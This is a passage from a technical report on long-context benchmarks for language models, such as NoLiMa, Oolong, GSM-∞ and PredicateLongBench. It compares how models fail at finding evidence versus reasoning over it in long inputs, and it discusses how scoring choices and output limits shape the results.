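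The median scope in LURCH is only 0.66%, which is about 680 tokens, or roughly one page, in a document of the median length (103,000 tokens). The minimum text needed is often smaller, because the researchers expanded the passages they found to whole paragraphs and tables. Questions that depend on most of a document, such as finding the most common complaint among a thousand hotel guests, are therefore rare even in LURCH, and the regression is weak evidence about how models handle them.

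## Finding the evidence and reasoning with it

A model that misses the conflict between two clauses of a lease may have overlooked one of the clauses, or it may have found both and failed to see that they conflict. Better search would help only with the first problem. Most benchmarks mark both errors simply as wrong answers. To distinguish the two errors, researchers have reworded the evidence, or given it directly to the model and checked whether the model still failed.

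### Needles without a literal match

In RULER's needle tasks, the question and the needle share a key. NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching"), which Ali Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" Finding the needle requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, because the needle doesn't mention the city.

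The haystacks consist of text from books. *HeadMem* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a memory method, counts 58 combinations of needle and question. Some require more steps of inference than others. If the text mentions that Stuart is vegan, working out who can't eat fish takes one step. Working out who can't eat brandade takes two, because it also depends on the fact that brandade contains salt cod.

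NoLiMa measures each model against its own base score, which comes from texts of no more than 1,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of that score. GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It stayed above that threshold up to 8,000 tokens but scored only 69.7% at 32,000. Most of the other models in the original study fell to less than half their base scores at that length. GPT-4o's high base score shows that it had the necessary background knowledge, but in longer texts it often failed to connect that knowledge to the right sentence.

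Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a task called QA-1, apparently RULER's SQuAD questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same lengths. Adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B handles word positions raised its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%, so missing knowledge can't explain all of its errors.

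Some larger models do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a cut-down version with four needles about people's diets, each placed at four depths. The table shows how many of the 16 cases each model got right when it had to answer without explaining its answer. Ten thousand characters is about 2,000 tokens, and a million is roughly 240,000.

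| Model | Inference needed | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One step | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | Two steps | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One step | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Two steps | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | One step | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two steps | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | One step | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Two steps | 10 | 8 | 4 |

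In a text far longer than the one GPT-4o failed on, GPT-5 found sentences that shared no words with the question. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got all the one-step cases right in the short text but missed half of them at a million characters. These are not official NoLiMa scores, and sixteen cases on one subject are too few to rank the models.

Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, missed five of the two-step cases in the shortest text and did no worse in the longest, so length doesn't seem to be the problem. It may have needed to work out the answer in writing. Banerjee and colleagues also ran a version in which models had to cite the relevant lines. When they let the models write up to three sentences of explanation first, accuracy rose by an average of 12 points on two-step questions and about two points on one-step questions. RULER's original prompts discouraged such explanations.

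A high score on RULER's needle tasks would poorly predict whether a model like GLM-5.2 can find a clause that the user describes in different words.

### Selecting the evidence first

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano did well on RULER but scored only 1.0% on NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) raised the score to 24.83% by having the model select passages before answering.

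Their method cuts the input into chunks of about 140 tokens, and the model processes each chunk separately. A small component, with fewer than 500,000 parameters, compares the model's internal representation of the question with those of the chunks. The same model then receives the best-matching chunks as a short prompt. The researchers trained the component on questions about Wikipedia and left the model unchanged.

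The model therefore had the knowledge to answer at least a quarter of the questions but almost never answered correctly when given the full text. The other three quarters are harder to explain because the selection step may have missed the needle, or the model may have received it but not made the connection.

Giving the model more chunks raised accuracy at first, because the needle was more likely to be among them, but then lowered it. In another test, Kinderman and colleagues always included the needle and varied the other chunks. Chunks that the selection method had ranked as relevant lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. So a model can miss the evidence among similar passages even in a short prompt.

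The same researchers also measured how well a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answers multi-step questions when given only the correct paragraphs. The table compares this with giving it no text, or the five best chunks that UNREAL could find among 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. MuSiQue's questions chain together more facts than HotpotQA's.

| What the model received | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
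| No text | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Five chunks chosen by UNREAL | 52.6% | 16.9% |
| Only the correct paragraphs | 64.3% | 47.5% |

On HotpotQA, imperfect paragraph selection lowered the score by about 12 points, and the model still missed 36% of the questions when given the correct paragraphs. On MuSiQue, the corresponding figures were 31 points and 53%. Only exact matches with the expected answer counted as correct, so some of the "errors" are probably correct answers in other words. Even so, the balance between errors in finding evidence and errors in using it differs a good deal between the two sets of questions, although they look alike.

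The top row is also relevant to RULER because it shows that a current model can answer more than a quarter of HotpotQA's questions from memory. The model would probably get a few more right under RULER's more lenient marking.

### Longer inputs with nothing left to find

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, researchers from the University of Illinois, Amazon and other institutions tried to rule out search. They took short problems that models could already solve and put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

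The study used three existing tests: GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). It added a simple task of its own, in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and must add up three of them.

To check retrieval, the researchers asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted a single wrong character as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems correctly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the evidence and the question. With the filler, its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral 7B recited 99% of the variable lists at that length but added up the right numbers only 2% of the time, down from 68%.

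Reciting a text on request doesn't prove that the model used it to solve the problem, and the essays might still have distracted the model. So the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, and then with "masked" filler, which is hidden from the model. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost at 30,000 tokens.

| Task | Score without filler (about) | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space, evidence next to question |
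|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 87% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

The losses in the masked condition are the most surprising, because the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version. The only difference was that the hidden filler still took up 30,000 positions, which put the evidence and the question much further apart by the model's count. The researchers link the losses to a bias in training, which probably gives models too little practice at such distances. The distance between evidence and question isn't the whole explanation, though, because scores also dropped in the last column, where the blank space came before the evidence.

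GSM8K suffered least in most columns, perhaps because the evidence for those problems included worked steps. The model had less reasoning left to do.

These results are evidence against treating needle scores as a measure of reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly perfect on RULER's needle tasks at 32,000 tokens, but at almost the same length it lost 12 to 85 points on problems whose evidence it could usually copy out.

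The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost no more than 7 points on any task and Gemini 2.0 no more than 4. Both still added up the variables perfectly. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, but guessing among four options would score 25%, so it was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. The researchers did not run the recitation test on these models, and all three are now old.

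The study also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant text, then solves the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The score also rose by almost six points without any filler, so some of the gain came from the extra step itself.

On RULER's own questions, the remedy helped GPT-4o only a little. At 128,000 tokens, its HotpotQA score rose from 63.2% to 65.4%, and its SQuAD score stayed at 88.2%. HotpotQA's two-step questions were much harder than SQuAD's. Without the remedy, GPT-4o's score fell eight points on HotpotQA between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, compared with two points on SQuAD.

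### Problems surrounded by other problems

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed whole GSM8K problems either in the middle or at the end of the input, with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without answers, or news and encyclopedia text. Each of the nine models was given 50 problems in a typical combination of conditions. They also ran a smaller test with science questions from ARC-Challenge.

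When the filler was worked solutions, some models did far worse on problems in the middle of the input than on problems at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token input but 8% of those in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 94% to zero. The drop was small for most newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 all stayed within four points of their scores at the end, though MiMo's successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, still lost 32 points.

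All nine models had trouble with unanswered problems. The four newer models were 16 to 56 percentage points less accurate on problems in the middle of the input than on problems at the end, depending on the model and the input length. GLM-5.1 solved every problem at the end of an 8,000-token input but only 64% of those in the middle.

Ordinary prose lowered scores much less. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the five older models, and only Qwen2.5-7B had a statistically significant drop, of about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash, which had lost 88 points among worked solutions, scored slightly higher in the middle of prose than at the end.

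Many of the models seem to have solved the wrong problem, although Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as failures of reasoning that depend on position. When the target problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When the researchers repeated the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within four points of their normal scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may explain the effect.

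In that case, the difficulty is picking out the right text. Yi-34B had similar trouble in RULER, returning values from neighbouring needles when the haystack consisted entirely of needles. Qwen2.5-7B's drop in ordinary prose needs another explanation, since the prose contained no other problems it could mix up with the right one. The ARC-Challenge results show the same pattern as the maths results. All nine models scored lower in the middle, but only Qwen2.5-7B's drop was large enough to rule out chance.

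The choice of filler matters as much as its length. In RULER's variable-tracking task, the lines of code stand out from the filler. A model that does well on this task might do much worse on a real program, where thousands of other variables surround the ones it needs. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that varied position, filler and length together for reasoning problems.

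### When a search tool chooses the passages

Banerjee and colleagues used four test sets to compare retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with giving the model long stretches of the original text. In RAG, a separate search program picks passages from a collection, and the model sees only those.

| Test set | Text | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic facts | Up to a million characters of invented one-sentence facts | Two planted facts |
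| Adapted NoLiMa | Up to a million characters of book text | One or two planted sentences, often with background knowledge |
| MultiHop-RAG | News articles | Two to four facts from different articles |
| QASPER-MP | Eleven research papers on language processing | Passages from one paper, which the question identifies by author or a few words of its title |

An example from the synthetic set asks which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. One sentence in the input names the company that launched the product, and another gives the company's location. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every input length. The surrounding facts were about other subjects, so this is an easy test of both finding the relevant facts and combining them.

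The news questions produced the clearest evidence against search. The search program divided 609 articles into 6,296 chunks. Its top ten results included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%. With those ten results, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the researchers supplied every relevant article along with 20 others, a total of about 58,000 tokens, the scores rose to 86%, 82% and 78%.

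Banerjee and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. The search program had to look through all 609 articles, whereas the full-text version always contained the evidence. The comparison also covers only 50 questions, though a larger run with 200 gave similar results for GLM-5.2, which scored 52.5% with ten search results and 88.5% with the articles.

Missing evidence doesn't explain the whole gap. GLM-5.2 scored only 74.0% with 200 search results, although in the smaller sample 200 results contained all the needed facts for 90% of the questions. Perhaps the chunks made less sense out of context, or the many near-matches interfered, as they did in Kinderman and colleagues' test.

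For the research papers, models answered questions using either the full papers or paragraphs found by search. Both approaches drew on the same 11 papers, which makes the comparison fairer. An AI grader gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. On the 38 questions that had an answer, five models' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 with the full papers and from 0.51 to 0.57 with the better of two search methods. The search methods returned only three paragraphs per question, which put them at some disadvantage.

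A further 12 questions had no answer in the paper. GPT-5 identified one of them as unanswerable when it had all the papers, and seven with one of the search methods. The fuller text seems to have made it more likely to answer anyway, a failure that RULER doesn't test for.

The title's claim that reading isn't the bottleneck is too strong. Models had to cite the lines that supported their answers. On the news questions, GPT-5 answered correctly and cited all the necessary lines only 28% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 8% of the time. A model can use a line without citing it, so these figures probably overstate the reading problem. Still, some answers may have come from memory, partial evidence or a lucky guess.

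In the adapted NoLiMa test, finding the evidence required reasoning. The search program ranked lines by how close their meaning was to the question's. In a million characters of text, it had to return 920 of 5,671 lines to include the needle for every two-step question. A second model that judged the relevance of each result cut this to 149, and for one-step questions it always put the needle first. Better reasoning makes the search easier, because someone who doesn't know that brandade contains fish has no reason to look for vegans.

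### Whether the findings conflict

Two papers use "retrieval" to mean different things. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, it means copying text out of the model's own input, which is roughly what RULER's needle tasks measure. In Banerjee and colleagues' paper, whose title blames retrieval, it means the work of the search program, and "reading" covers everything the model does with the text it receives, including finding the evidence in it. If a model has a whole lease in its context window and overlooks clause 88, that is a retrieval failure by the first paper's definition and a reading failure by the second's.

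The comparisons differ as well. The padding experiments compare a long input with a short one containing the same evidence, which measures how much length hurts performance. For the news articles and research papers, Banerjee and colleagues compared a long input with search results. GPT-5 missed 14% of the news questions, but the researchers didn't test the models on the relevant passages alone, so the misses might be due to the length of the input or the difficulty of the questions.

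The choice of model may matter most. The large losses from padding occurred in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o lost little in the same study. GPT-5 showed almost no effect of length on the synthetic facts, but those questions needed only two facts and one easy connection, so the result doesn't establish that length no longer harms reasoning in the best models. In LURCH, recent models still scored somewhat lower at a given length on questions with more dependent steps. Repeating the masked-filler experiment on a current large model, with problems hard enough to challenge it, would be a much better test.

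The newer results suggest that when a question depends on a few facts, strong models have more trouble finding all the evidence and telling it apart from similar text than drawing the conclusion. RULER's harder needle tasks are relevant to both retrieval problems.

RULER gives partial credit in the four-value and four-query tasks, so the average score doesn't show how often a model finds all four values. A model that averages 90% may have found all four in as many as 90% of the texts, if it misses them all at once, or in as few as 60%, if it misses one at a time. This difference matters when an answer depends on all four. RULER's program already checks each value separately, so it could report the share of complete answers without new tests.

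## Tests that require computation over the whole input

Finding the most common complaint in a thousand hotel reviews requires using nearly all of them. Of RULER's tasks, word counting comes closest to this, but a model can usually get the answer from an excerpt. Since 2024, several research groups have built tests meant to rule out such shortcuts, though most are still synthetic.

### Changing lists and repeated requests

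*Michelangelo* (Vodrahalli, Ontañón and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, includes a task called latent list. Most of the input consists of commands that change a list, and the model must answer a question about the result, such as the sum of the first two numbers. In an invented example, the list starts as 3, 8. The commands are to add 5 at the end, remove the first number, reverse the order and add 2 at the end. This leaves 5, 8, 2, so the sum is 13. If the reversal had come before the removal, the list would be 8, 3, 2 and the sum would be 11.

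Searching for the answer doesn't work, because no line contains it and the lines all look alike. The tester gets the correct answer by running the commands. The task resembles the harder levels of StateBench, where the answer also depends on a long series of earlier changes.

Michelangelo's multi-round co-reference task, or MRCR, first appeared with Gemini 1.5. The input is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for poems, essays and other short texts, and some of the requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the third poem about otters. OpenAI published its own version in 2025, using conversations written by GPT-4o that each contain two, four or eight identical requests. The score reflects how closely the model's text matches the original.

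The otter poems in MRCR don't stand out the way Kamradt's sandwich sentence did, because the rest of the conversation is similar writing. The model also has to know which poem came third. Apart from that, MRCR is a retrieval task. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of basic counting rather than reasoning. That seems right, since the model never has to count beyond eight or draw any conclusion from the poems.

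The best models now score above 90% on MRCR. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the eight-request version with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% at those lengths. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0%, while the average for the eight models it lists is 38.9%.

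### Following links through a graph

Graphwalks, which OpenAI also released in 2025, gives the model a long list of links between named points, called nodes. A tiny version might have the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and D→F. In one type of question, the model must list the nodes that a breadth-first search, which explores a graph one step at a time, reaches from a starting node. In this example, D and E are two steps from A. A model that overlooks the link from A to C will still find D through B, but it will miss E.

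Jain and Velingker (2026) point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* that one pass through the list isn't enough. The link from C to E may come before the link from A to C, and a reader who sees the C-to-E link first has no reason to remember it.

The other type of question asks for a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. The parents of D are B and C. This type is closer to a needle task with several values, because each relevant line contains the name in the question.

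Graphwalks scores use F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answers that it gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If ten of a graph's 100 nodes are correct and a model lists all 100, its recall is 100% but its precision is 10%, so its F1 is 18%. The same strategy would get full marks on RULER's variable tracking task.

Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1% on breadth-first questions with 256,000 tokens and 79.4% with a million, according to Agentpedia, a website that took the figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9% and 68.1% at the same lengths. On parent questions with a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5%.

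The 18-point gap between Mythos 5's two scores at a million tokens is informative because the inputs have the same form and length. The need to chain several lookups probably explains much of the gap, although a breadth-first question may also require finding more links.

Developers don't report these tests consistently. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes MRCR scores but none for Graphwalks. The long-context section of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 has only one test, ProgramBench, in which a model gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on the 166 tasks that Anthropic counted. Some attempts filled the whole million-token window, and Anthropic argues that the work is close to what customers do. But the score depends heavily on programming skill, so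 it doesn't measure how much a model's performance drops as its input gets longer.

### Small stories in long books

BABILong, from 2024, hides short reasoning problems in irrelevant text, usually old novels. The problems come from bAbI, a set of 20 simple task types that test skills such as deduction and tracking time and place. An invented example scatters three facts through a novel: Mary picked up the apple, Mary went to the kitchen, and Mary went to the garden. The model must then say where the apple is. No sentence places the apple in the garden, so the model has to combine the facts in order.

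*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), which introduced the BABILong benchmark, reported that GPT-4 Turbo failed across about three quarters of its 128,000-token window. *BABILong* (2024) extended the comparison to other models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mamba. Like RULER's variable tracking, though, the task has a few relevant sentences that look nothing like the text around them, so using a longer novel as the surrounding text adds more to ignore but no more reasoning.

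### Arithmetic with the operations counted

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised most of RULER for requiring little reasoning, and its variable tracking task for using filler that is too easy to recognise. In *GSM-∞*, they generate school arithmetic problems and set the number of operations and the amount of irrelevant text separately, so a longer problem can also be harder.

The generator starts with a network of quantities, each calculated from others. It picks one quantity to ask about, works out which calculations lead to it, and counts them. Templates then turn the network into sentences about zoos, schools or film festivals. A very short problem might read:

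```
The number of owls in North Zoo equals 3.
The number of foxes in North Zoo equals twice the number of owls in North Zoo.
The number of owls in South Zoo equals 4 more than the number of foxes in North Zoo.
How many animals are there in North Zoo?
```

The answer is nine, after one multiplication and one addition. The addition isn't stated in the text, so the model has to infer it from the word "animals". The sentence about South Zoo is noise, because the number it gives depends on the foxes in North Zoo, but nothing in North Zoo depends on that number. A program can add any number of such sentences without changing the answer. They look exactly like the sentences that matter, so even a search program that easily discards other filler can't tell them apart.

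The problems come in three sets. "Symbolic" problems use bare variables, as in "v1235 equals v1468 plus 1", and ask for every variable with a certain value. "Medium" problems have hidden additions and subtractions, and "hard" ones also have hidden multiplications and divisions. Some problems run in reverse, giving the total and asking for one of the parts. On the medium set, 17 of 18 models did worse on reversed problems.

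The score is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the number of operations, starting at two and ending where accuracy drops below 5%. A model that solved every problem with up to 52 operations and none beyond that would score about 5,000. The table shows the average score over the three sets and the first tested number of operations at which accuracy on hard problems without noise was below 50%.

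| Model | Operations at which accuracy is below half | No noise | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 618 | 184 | 150 | 109 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the five models without noise but ranked fourth at 32,000 tokens, where it lost 91% of its score. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 71%. Skill at arithmetic was therefore a poor predictor of which model would do best in a long text, and RULER scores were not much better. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 94.8% on RULER at 32,000 tokens but lost more than three quarters of its score on this test at the same length.

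As the number of operations rose, accuracy usually followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near 100% at first, fell slowly, then dropped steeply and levelled off near zero. For three models of very different ability, such a curve explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy on medium problems.

If a model had the same small chance of error at every operation, accuracy would fall fastest at the beginning. With a 1% chance, it would be 90% after about ten operations and 50% after about 69. A curve that starts flat means that each additional operation is more likely to go wrong as the problem grows. The model may lose track of earlier results, or it may run out of room to write. Zhou and colleagues found that some models hit a 4,000-token limit on their answers in an early version of their easiest set, and they changed the question to avoid this.

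The results are old. Reasoning models, which write out their working, already did far better without noise. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100 operations before its accuracy on hard problems fell below 50%. Zhou and colleagues didn't test these models with noise because it was too slow and expensive, so the study can't show how well they handle problems that combine many operations with noise.

### Classifying a thousand messages and counting them

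Oolong is the closest of these tests to the hotel reviews. In its synthetic half, the input is a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user number. The model has to classify each text, then answer a question about the totals. With text messages, it might have to determine whether spam became more common after a certain date, or which of several users sent the most. The messages carry no labels, so the model can't find the spam by searching for that word.

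Bertsch and colleagues built the lists from ten existing text-classification datasets, two of which they kept for development. They chose categories that people find easy and removed any text that two fairly modest models both misclassified. For each list, a program picks a random mix of categories, draws texts to match, and assigns users and dates. There are 400 test questions at each length, from 1,000 to four million tokens.

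The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, which gives the researchers correct answers to questions such as how many spells of a certain kind the players cast. The players chat, argue about rules and sometimes revise earlier events, so they may mention one spell many times. Inputs range from one episode, about 55,000 tokens, to 24 episodes.

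Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens on both halves. Gemini 3 Pro was the best overall, but at 256,000 tokens on the synthetic half it was about level with a Claude Sonnet model. The newest models tested include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so these scores are about a year behind the current models.

To find out whether the difficulty came from classifying the texts or counting them, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the same lists with the correct category written beside every text. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gain did not consistently grow with the length of the list, which it would have done if classification errors had accumulated. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the relevant entries and counting them.

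The marking makes long lists look somewhat worse than they are. For numerical answers, a model that gives the number g when the correct number is c gets

0.75^|c − g|

of a point. It gets 75% if it is off by one, but only 6% if it is off by ten. A model that miscounts by 2% would therefore get 75% on a count of 50 and 6% on a count of 500. Some of the decline with length could occur even if the model counted with the same relative accuracy throughout. Questions that ask for a category, a date or a comparison don't have this problem.

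Many low scores come from missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its reasoning limit without giving an answer on 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on the synthetic questions, although it beat GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the transcripts. It tried to label every entry before working out which ones mattered, and about a quarter of its sampled reasoning traces included debate over whether the task was possible.

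GPT-5.2 tended to refuse questions. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of them and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Over all questions, GPT-5.2 answered roughly 17% correctly and GPT-5 roughly 37%. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, so a good score on finding and copying the third poem was a poor guide to how it would handle a long count. Its lower overall score may mean that it was worse at counting, or that it judged its chances more realistically.

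### Five words in alphabetical order

PredicateLongBench, which two NVIDIA researchers published in July 2026, removes meaning altogether. In the main version, Jain and Velingker give the model about 26,000 random strings of eight letters, a total of about 128,000 tokens. Somewhere in the list, five consecutive strings are in alphabetical order, and the model has to return them. The relevant part might look like this:

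```
wqzhtkab bdmrovxe fkauwyzn hzpqlcti mnbevsog tcxyaard auwkjfhm
```

The answer is the five strings from "bdmrovxe" to "tcxyaard". To make such a passage, the program draws seven random strings, sorts them, and swaps the first and last so that the run can't extend in either direction. It then checks the rest of the list for other runs. A list this long would contain about 180 runs of five or more by chance, and the program swaps words until none is left. Hundreds of runs of four remain, which the model has to reject.

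Jain and Velingker then change one thing at a time. The table shows the percentage of 100 lists each model got right with reasoning set to high and an output limit of about 16,000 tokens.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Eight near-sorted decoys, scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight near-sorted decoys, close to the run | 98 | 70 | 64 |
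| Twenty lists, with false runs across the boundaries | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Real documents: find the run | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, decoys scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, decoys close to the run | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Open-weight models mostly failed even without decoys. MiniMax 2.7 and GLM-5.1 found 8% of the runs, and Qwen-3.5 397B found none. NVIDIA had measured the same Qwen model at 90.1% on RULER with a million tokens. The output limit accounts for an unknown part of this gap.

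The cleanest comparison in the study is between finding a run of five and finding the longest run, because only the question changes. The lists and correct answers are the same, since the planted run of five is also the longest. A model can stop once it finds a run of five words, but to confirm that a run is the longest, it has to check the whole list and keep track of the longest run so far. Opus 4.6 scored 97% when asked for the run of five and 23% when asked for the longest run.

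Searching more words is also harder when the token count stays the same. Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit about 60,000 words into 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The model could write up to 128,000 tokens in both cases, so these scores aren't comparable with the 62% in the table. RULER plots scores against token count, which can be misleading because two inputs of 128,000 tokens can differ by a factor of two in the number of items to check.

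### A puzzling result

The near-sorted decoys had the largest effect. Each is a sequence of five words with two swapped, as if "hzpqlcti" and "mnbevsog" had changed places in the example. Eight of these, scattered through the list, reduced Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1%. When Jain and Velingker put the same kind of decoys next to the correct run, the score was 98%. They suggest that the model detects a cluster as a distinctive region and then searches it closely.

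The collapse is hard to explain. Five words can be arranged in 120 orders, and ten of those are one swap away from alphabetical order. A list of 26,000 random words therefore contains roughly 2,000 near-sorted stretches of five even without decoys. Opus 4.6 handled those 97% of the time. Adding eight decoys should make almost no difference, and Jain and Velingker don't discuss why it does.

Some other feature of the scattered version may be responsible, or there may be a mistake in how the program built or marked it. The results for real documents add to the doubt. In those tests, the list is the words of a contract, novel or report in their original order, the target run has six to ten words, and scattered decoys lowered Opus's score by only 12 points. Jain and Velingker think real words help the model tell the runs apart. Until someone reproduces and explains the collapse, it is weak evidence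 that models confuse near-sorted sequences with sorted ones.

In the version with twenty lists, the end of each list and the start of the next form an alphabetical run that doesn't count because it crosses a boundary. There are 19 of these decoys and only one correct run, so a model that ignored the boundaries and chose among the runs at random would be right 5% of the time. All three models scored near that level.

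The third kind belongs to a separate task, in which each of five consecutive words must meet its own condition, such as starting with "qz" or containing "br". In the basic version, no other word in the list meets any of the conditions. A single match therefore reveals the location, which makes this close to a needle task, and GPT-5.4 scored 95%. In another version, 5% of the words meet each condition, so a model that finds a match must also check whether the neighbouring words fit. GPT-5.4's score fell to 5% and Opus 4.6's to 7%.

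This also weakens the paper's conclusion that comparing neighbouring words is harder for models than checking words one by one, because the basic versions of the two tasks also differ in how many partial matches they contain. In the alphabetical task, about half of neighbouring pairs are in order by chance, so the list is full of partial matches, while the basic version of the other task has none. Once partial matches were common in both, Opus 4.6 did far worse at checking words one by one, although the question in that version also asked for all matching sequences.

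### How much the output limit explains

Jain and Velingker say the output limit is the main cause of failure. A model limited to 16,000 output tokens can't copy out a list of 128,000 tokens, or write even one token for each of its 26,000 words, so it has to do most of the search without writing anything down. Opus 4.6 still finds the run 97% of the time under these conditions, compared with 25% when its reasoning is turned off.

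The limit clearly mattered for GPT-5.4, which scored 62% on the basic task with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 92% with 128,000. Its score on finding the longest run also improved a great deal, though it remained well below the basic-task score. Raising the limit hardly helped with scattered near-sorted decoys or twenty lists. The limit therefore explains many of the failures in the table but not the largest drops.

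It also makes the ranking of models unreliable. Jain and Velingker told Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep within 16,000 tokens and gave each a reasoning budget of 12,000. They let GPT-5.4 write up to 128,000 tokens, which gave it no reason to keep its answers short, then counted every answer longer than 16,000 as wrong. With the full allowance, GPT-5.4 scored 92%, close to Opus 4.6's 97%, so the 35-point gap in the table may be due more to how much the two models tend to write than to their ability.

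Letting a model generate more tokens doesn't always help. Jain and Velingker raised Opus 4.6's limit to 64,000 tokens on five lists where it had run out. It ran out again on some of them, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. The visible reasoning of open-weight models sometimes reached the right place in the list, then became uncertain and repeated the same line over and over. In Oolong, a higher reasoning setting likewise helped GPT-5 nano only up to about 64,000 tokens.

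An unfinished answer is still a failure for the user, but it is a failure to plan. A model could avoid it by writing more concisely, without getting any better at comparing or counting. Published scores would be easier to interpret if they listed unanswered questions separately from wrong answers, as Bertsch and colleagues do for several models.

### Reasoning or careful scanning

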